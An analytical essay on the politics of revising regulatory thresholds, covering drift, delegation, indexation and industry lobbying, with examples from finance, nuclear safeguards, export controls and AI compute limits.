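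*Privatizing Risk without Privatizing the Welfare State* (Hacker 2004) summarizes political scientists' usual theory that policy is more stable when more people or institutions have to consent, when they disagree more, and when each is more united internally. This theory explains thresholds poorly. The Treasury could have raised the cash threshold on its own but has not done so in 54 years. Congress needed majorities in two chambers and a president's signature to change the bank threshold, yet it quintupled that threshold after eight years. The IAEA's preference for consensus fits the theory better, but its Board still rewrote the small quantities protocol.

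The cost of enforcing a stricter threshold matters most when those who control the threshold also pay it. IAEA members fund inspections, so lowering the significant quantity would raise their own costs. The Treasury leaves most of the work of cash reporting to banks, so it can let inflation tighten the rule at little expense to itself. Cost therefore helps explain why both thresholds stayed fixed, even though critics think the significant quantity is too lenient and the cash reporting threshold too strict.

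Organized interests better explain the direction of revisions. Computer makers and midsize banks asked for higher limits and got them. Banks also want a higher cash-reporting threshold, but they disagree among themselves about the figure and face organized opposition from the government investigators who use the reports. Companies that sell private investments gain customers as inflation brings more households above the accredited-investor thresholds, so they can get what they want if the figures stay the same.

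A formula clearly makes a difference, since the merger threshold changes every year without anyone having to decide to change it. Review dates alone have achieved much less. The SEC completed its reviews but left its thresholds unchanged, the Treasury's review ran years late, and the Basel Committee abolished its schedule.

Setting a date might work better if the law required a decision by then instead of a review. *The Politics of Rulemaking in the United States* (Yackee, 2019) surveys studies finding that American agencies are more likely to finish a proposed rule when a statute sets a deadline, and more likely to issue a rule at all when the statute requires it rather than merely allows it. These studies cover agency rules in general, so they are only indirect evidence about revising a numerical threshold. But they suggest that the EU's instruction to amend its compute threshold "when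 necessary", with no deadline, will work much as if amendment were optional.

### Leaving a law alone as a strategy

Hacker argues that blocking an update can be a way of changing policy. The main example is a clause in a 1974 American law on workplace benefits, which hardly anyone noticed at the time. It exempted health plans from state regulation if employers financed them directly. Employers rushed to set up these plans, partly to avoid sharing medical risks with other firms. They then only had to stop Congress from revising the clause, which was much easier than passing a law to get the same result.

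Hacker expects drift where the officials who apply a law have little discretion and the legislature finds it hard to pass a new one. Numerical thresholds leave officials almost no discretion. A bank teller, for example, cannot treat a $10,000 threshold as if it were $73,000.

People who want change can sometimes get around a fixed number. They can add a new rule beside the old one ("layering"), as the SEC did when it kept its wealth test but also let people qualify through professional certifications. Officials can also turn an existing rule to a new purpose ("conversion"). The European Commission has some room to do this through its guidelines on which operations count towards the 10²⁵ threshold.

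Hacker acknowledges that not all drift is deliberate. When Congress froze the labor board's thresholds in 1959, inflation did not come up in the debates. The SEC, by contrast, asked in 2020 whether to adjust its figures and then left them unchanged, so the drift since then has been a choice. A claim that somebody used drift as a strategy should rest on evidence that someone proposed an update and someone else stopped it, not only on evidence of who gained.

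Drift also becomes harder to reverse over time. Galvin and Hacker argue that it creates new interests and alliances, which then shape later reforms. Fully adjusting the accredited-investor thresholds for inflation in the 1980s would have excluded few existing investors, but doing so in 2022 would have disqualified about 12 percent of households. The firms that sell to those households would have had good reason to object.

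### Why legislators delegate or index

Legislators who cannot agree to update a law may still agree to let an agency do it. Callander and Krehbiel (2012), in *Gridlock and Delegation in a Changing World*, explain this with a two-period model. In a simple version, outcomes lie on a scale from 0 (very strict) to 2 (very lenient). One group of legislators wants 0, another wants 2, and no bill can pass without support from both. The current law produces an outcome of 1.5. Before the second period, events will push it to either 1 or 2, with equal probability.

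If the outcome moves to 2, the lenient group has exactly what it wants and blocks any correction. If it moves to 1, the strict group is better off and does the same. The two groups could promise in advance to correct drift in either direction, but whichever group gained from the drift would break the promise.

Now suppose they can hand the decision to an agency that will keep the outcome at 1.5. In the model, each group's loss is the square of the distance between the outcome and the one it wants, summed over both periods.

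| | Loss for the strict group | Loss for the lenient group |
|---|---|---|
| Law left alone | 1.5² + ½(1² + 2²) = 4.75 | 0.5² + ½(1² + 0²) = 0.75 |
| Agency keeps the outcome at 1.5 | 1.5² + 1.5² = 4.5 | 0.5² + 0.5² = 0.5 |

Both groups prefer the agency because they are averse to risk. They would accept any agency whose preferred outcome was between about 1.39 and 1.54. Once they have delegated, overruling the agency requires both groups' consent, and one group would refuse because it would be worse off.

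The model assumes that the agency always acts, because changing a policy takes no effort. The Treasury and the SEC had the authority to change their dollar figures but left them alone. A real agency that wants to change a number has to gather evidence, answer comments and perhaps defend itself in court, while keeping the old number takes almost no effort. The model also leaves out lobbying and assumes that the agency knows no more than the legislators. It is therefore a better explanation of why legislatures delegate than of what agencies do afterwards.

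Indexation updates a threshold even if the agency does nothing, but it is less obvious why politicians would agree to it. Weaver (1988), in *Automatic Government*, points out that programs making up more than a third of the US federal budget were adjusted automatically, even though this denies legislators the chance to vote for popular increases.

Legislators give up less credit by indexing regulatory thresholds than by indexing benefits. Few voters would reward a legislator for raising a bank threshold, and many might blame one if a newly exempt bank then failed. A legislator who votes once for a formula does not have to vote for each later increase. The wish to avoid blame may therefore make indexation more attractive for thresholds than for benefits.

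Legislators can also suspend a formula after adopting it. Feenberg and Rosen report in *Promises, Promises* (1988) that ten American states indexed their income taxes before 1985, and that seven of them later suspended indexing for a year or more. Suspension raises revenue when prices are rising, because inflation pushes taxpayers into higher brackets. Freezing a threshold for bank audits brings in no such revenue, so a formula for adjusting that threshold may last longer.

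A durable formula also preserves any error in the starting figure. The Congressional Research Service's *Automatic Cost of Living Adjustments* describes an argument that indexing a benefit implies a kind of guarantee, which makes later changes more contentious. Indexing a threshold could have the same effect, because a bank that has planned its growth around a rising limit would see a freeze as a broken promise.

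### What lobbying studies have measured

American agencies usually publish a proposed rule, invite written comments and then issue a final version. Companies can also meet officials privately, often before a proposal exists.

Access to those meetings is very unequal. Krawiec (2013), in *Don't "Screw Joe the Plummer"*, examined logs of meetings on the Volcker rule, the part of the Dodd-Frank Act that limits banks' ability to trade for their own profit and invest in hedge funds. Five agencies had begun publishing these logs after the act passed. In the 15 months before the agencies proposed a rule, financial firms, their trade groups and their lawyers accounted for 93.1 percent of the meetings. Everyone else, including labor unions, public-interest groups, researchers and the senators who had sponsored the provision, had 31 meetings, compared with 27 for JPMorgan Chase alone.

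Krawiec seems to count a group meeting once for each organization present, so the figures describe attendance better than the number of separate meetings, but the imbalance is too large for this to explain. The counts do not show whether the meetings changed the rule. Of the roughly 8,000 letters from the public, 91 percent were copies of one form letter, and few of the rest discussed the technical choices the agencies faced.

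Yackee and Yackee (2006) compared almost 1,700 comments with the final versions of more than 30 federal rules from 1994 to 2001. They found that only business comments influenced the final rules, and that this influence grew with the share of comments that came from business. Haeder and Yackee (2015) studied more than 1,500 regulations under review by the president's budget office and found that the regulations were more likely to change when only business groups had lobbied.

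*Meetings, Comments, and the Distributive Politics of Rulemaking* (Libgober, 2020) uses share prices as another measure of lobbying success, tracking them in the minutes and hours after the Fed announced rules under the Dodd-Frank Act. Companies that had met Fed officials before a proposal gained more than their most similar competitors that had not. Companies that had sent comments did about as well after the final rule as similar competitors that had not. Libgober's explanation is that meetings happen while officials still have the most freedom, and that meetings are more likely than comments to reach the people who make the decision.

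The unusual share-price gains for companies that met or commented totaled tens of billions of dollars, but that figure is not a reliable estimate of lobbying's effect. A company might seek a meeting because it already has a strong case, and its shares would then rise even if the meeting changed nothing. Libgober accepts this and calls the claim that lobbying caused the gains plausible but more speculative.

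Carpenter and colleagues (2022) collected more than 260,000 comments on Dodd-Frank rules and identified over 6,000 organizations that had lobbied. Wealthier organizations were more likely to take part and had more success in getting their points into the final documents. Their legal and technical expertise seems to explain much of this advantage, while campaign donations explain little. Paying for experts to help poorer groups would therefore probably do more to even out influence over a technical threshold than limiting donations would.

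These studies probably miss a good deal of lobbying. In *Lawyers as Lobbyists*, Libgober and Carpenter (2024) find that exceptions in the American disclosure law let many powerful advocates classify their work as legal advice. Business does not always win, however, and in *Assessing Business Advantage in Washington Lobbying*, Hojnacki, Marchetti and colleagues (2015) describe the academic evidence on its success as more equivocal than popular accounts. All of this research is about American policy, and much of it is about finance, so it is an uncertain guide to how the European Commission will respond to AI developers.

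### Persuasion or capture

Companies often have information that regulators need. Anthropic's disclosure about its training compute, for example, corrected outside estimates. A regulator that refused to meet developers would set worse thresholds. Officials who change a threshold after hearing from an industry may simply be responding to new information.

When an agency changes a threshold after hearing from industry, it is hard to tell whether it learned something from the firms or was captured, meaning that it serves the industry it regulates at the public's expense. Suppose 20 firms tell an agency that compliance costs twice what it assumed, and the agency raises the threshold. The firms may be right, the agency may have given in to pressure, or it may have planned the increase all along. The letters and the final rule could look the same in all three cases. Yackee distinguishes influence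 from capture for this reason, and reports that businesses influenced some of 36 Department of Transportation rules without dominating the process. Comments from state and local officials may have helped prevent businesses from dominating by giving the department other sources of information.

The best way to tell whether companies persuaded officials or captured them is to check what the companies claimed. GAO checked with the manufacturers that officials had named to justify the 2002 computer limit, and its findings are strong evidence that the officials relied too much on industry, but do not prove that they were trying to serve it. When officials justified two earlier increases, they left out evidence about clusters even though it favored the computer makers, and carelessness explains that better than capture does.

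### Who pushes hardest

The benefits of moving a threshold are concentrated among firms near it. Suppose a regulator is thinking of raising a safety threshold from $100 million in sales to $120 million. Ten firms have sales between the two figures, and each would save $2 million a year. The additional accidents would cost 100 million people a total of $30 million a year. The increase would do more harm than good, but each firm has $2 million a year at stake and each member of the public has 30 cents, so the firms will hire lawyers to argue for it and hardly anyone else will write to the regulator.

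Firms below a threshold also lobby if they expect to grow past it, as Silicon Valley Bank did. Even a firm with no prospect of being covered may have an interest in the rule. Libgober quotes a letter from Summit Bank & Trust, which expected to be exempt from new rules on debit-card fees but feared losing revenue if payment networks could not treat its customers separately.

Very large companies may want a lower threshold. Any reasonable threshold would cover them, so a lower one adds nothing to their own costs but imposes costs on smaller rivals, which often find them harder to bear. Visa and Mastercard wanted the Fed to apply its debit-card rules to newer competitors such as PayPal, but the Fed declined. An incumbent can still be right about where the danger is, so a regulator should check its evidence as carefully as that of firms seeking an exemption.

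This pattern has exceptions. Hedge funds mostly asked for narrow restrictions in the Volcker rule that would protect their own business, including investments from banks. Krawiec had thought some of them might support the rule because it would weaken competing banks.

Officials rarely lower thresholds deliberately. The merger threshold fell in 2010 and 2021, but only because its formula tracks national income, which had fallen. Lowering a threshold immediately creates work for identifiable firms and gives the regulator more to supervise, while nobody can identify the accidents it prevents. Officials have tightened rules mainly where those affected had little political influence, such as shopkeepers near the border and countries with very little nuclear material. The 2023 chip rule is an exception because it hurt Nvidia, but BIS was responding to an obvious workaround.

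This matters most for compute thresholds, which must be lowered repeatedly to keep covering models of the same capability. Such reductions are politically the hardest kind of change, whereas inflation tightens many frozen dollar thresholds without a vote.

### Safeguards for the process

A published formula leaves fewer occasions for lobbying because officials only do arithmetic, but it makes influence over the starting figure and index more valuable. *The More It Changes, the More It Stays the Same* observes that indexing can make sense for policymakers who want their preferences to last until a later legislature acts. This is another reason to review the starting figure first. Where no index is reliable, as with algorithmic efficiency, part of the decision must be left to judgment. Brookings' *In Good Times and Bad* recommends a similar division for Medicare, the American health program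 for older people, by indexing revenue and delegating more decisions about spending.

A duty to give reasons helps only if breaching it has consequences, as it did for FinCEN's border order but not for the computer limit. American courts expect agencies to explain new rules and respond to serious comments, though Yackee notes that courts generally defer to agencies on technical questions.

These duties mostly apply when an agency changes something, so keeping an outdated number is the easiest option. A better law would require a reasoned decision by a set date, with the same standard of evidence for raising, lowering or keeping the threshold. It would also state what the threshold is meant to hold constant. Yackee's study of 40 rules found that agencies were less responsive to interest groups when Congress had given them clear instructions.

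Independent advisers can check what companies say and represent people who have no lobbyists. They need access to confidential data, a budget of their own and a right to a published reply. The SEC's staff twice recommended indexing the accredited-investor figures, but the figures were not indexed. Legislators can also counter lobbying. Krawiec cites evidence that interest groups have less influence on rules that receive more congressional attention.

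Expiry dates force a decision, but what happens on expiry determines who benefits. If the whole duty lapses, companies that dislike it only have to block its renewal. If the threshold falls to a stricter level, they have a reason to bring regulators good evidence for a higher one. Expiry can also prompt corrections, as with FinCEN's successive border orders, though lawsuits contributed to those changes.

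Limiting how much a threshold can change in each revision guards against sudden capture or panic. If Congress had allowed itself to raise the bank threshold by no more than 25 percent at a time, going from $50 billion to $250 billion would have taken eight decisions. But a limit can also stop a regulator from keeping up with technology. If algorithms become six times as efficient each year and the regulator may only halve a compute threshold annually, after two years the threshold will be nine times the level that would hold capability constant. Callander and Krehbiel's model has the same trade-off, since restrictions on an agency can prevent it from correcting for large shifts.

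A more useful limit on revisions would depend on how much conditions have changed. Officials could use a simple procedure to make any adjustment supported by an agreed measure of that change, but a larger adjustment would need a full review and a separate decision. Under this limit, Congress would have had to defend most of its 2018 increase in the bank threshold openly as a decision to regulate fewer banks.
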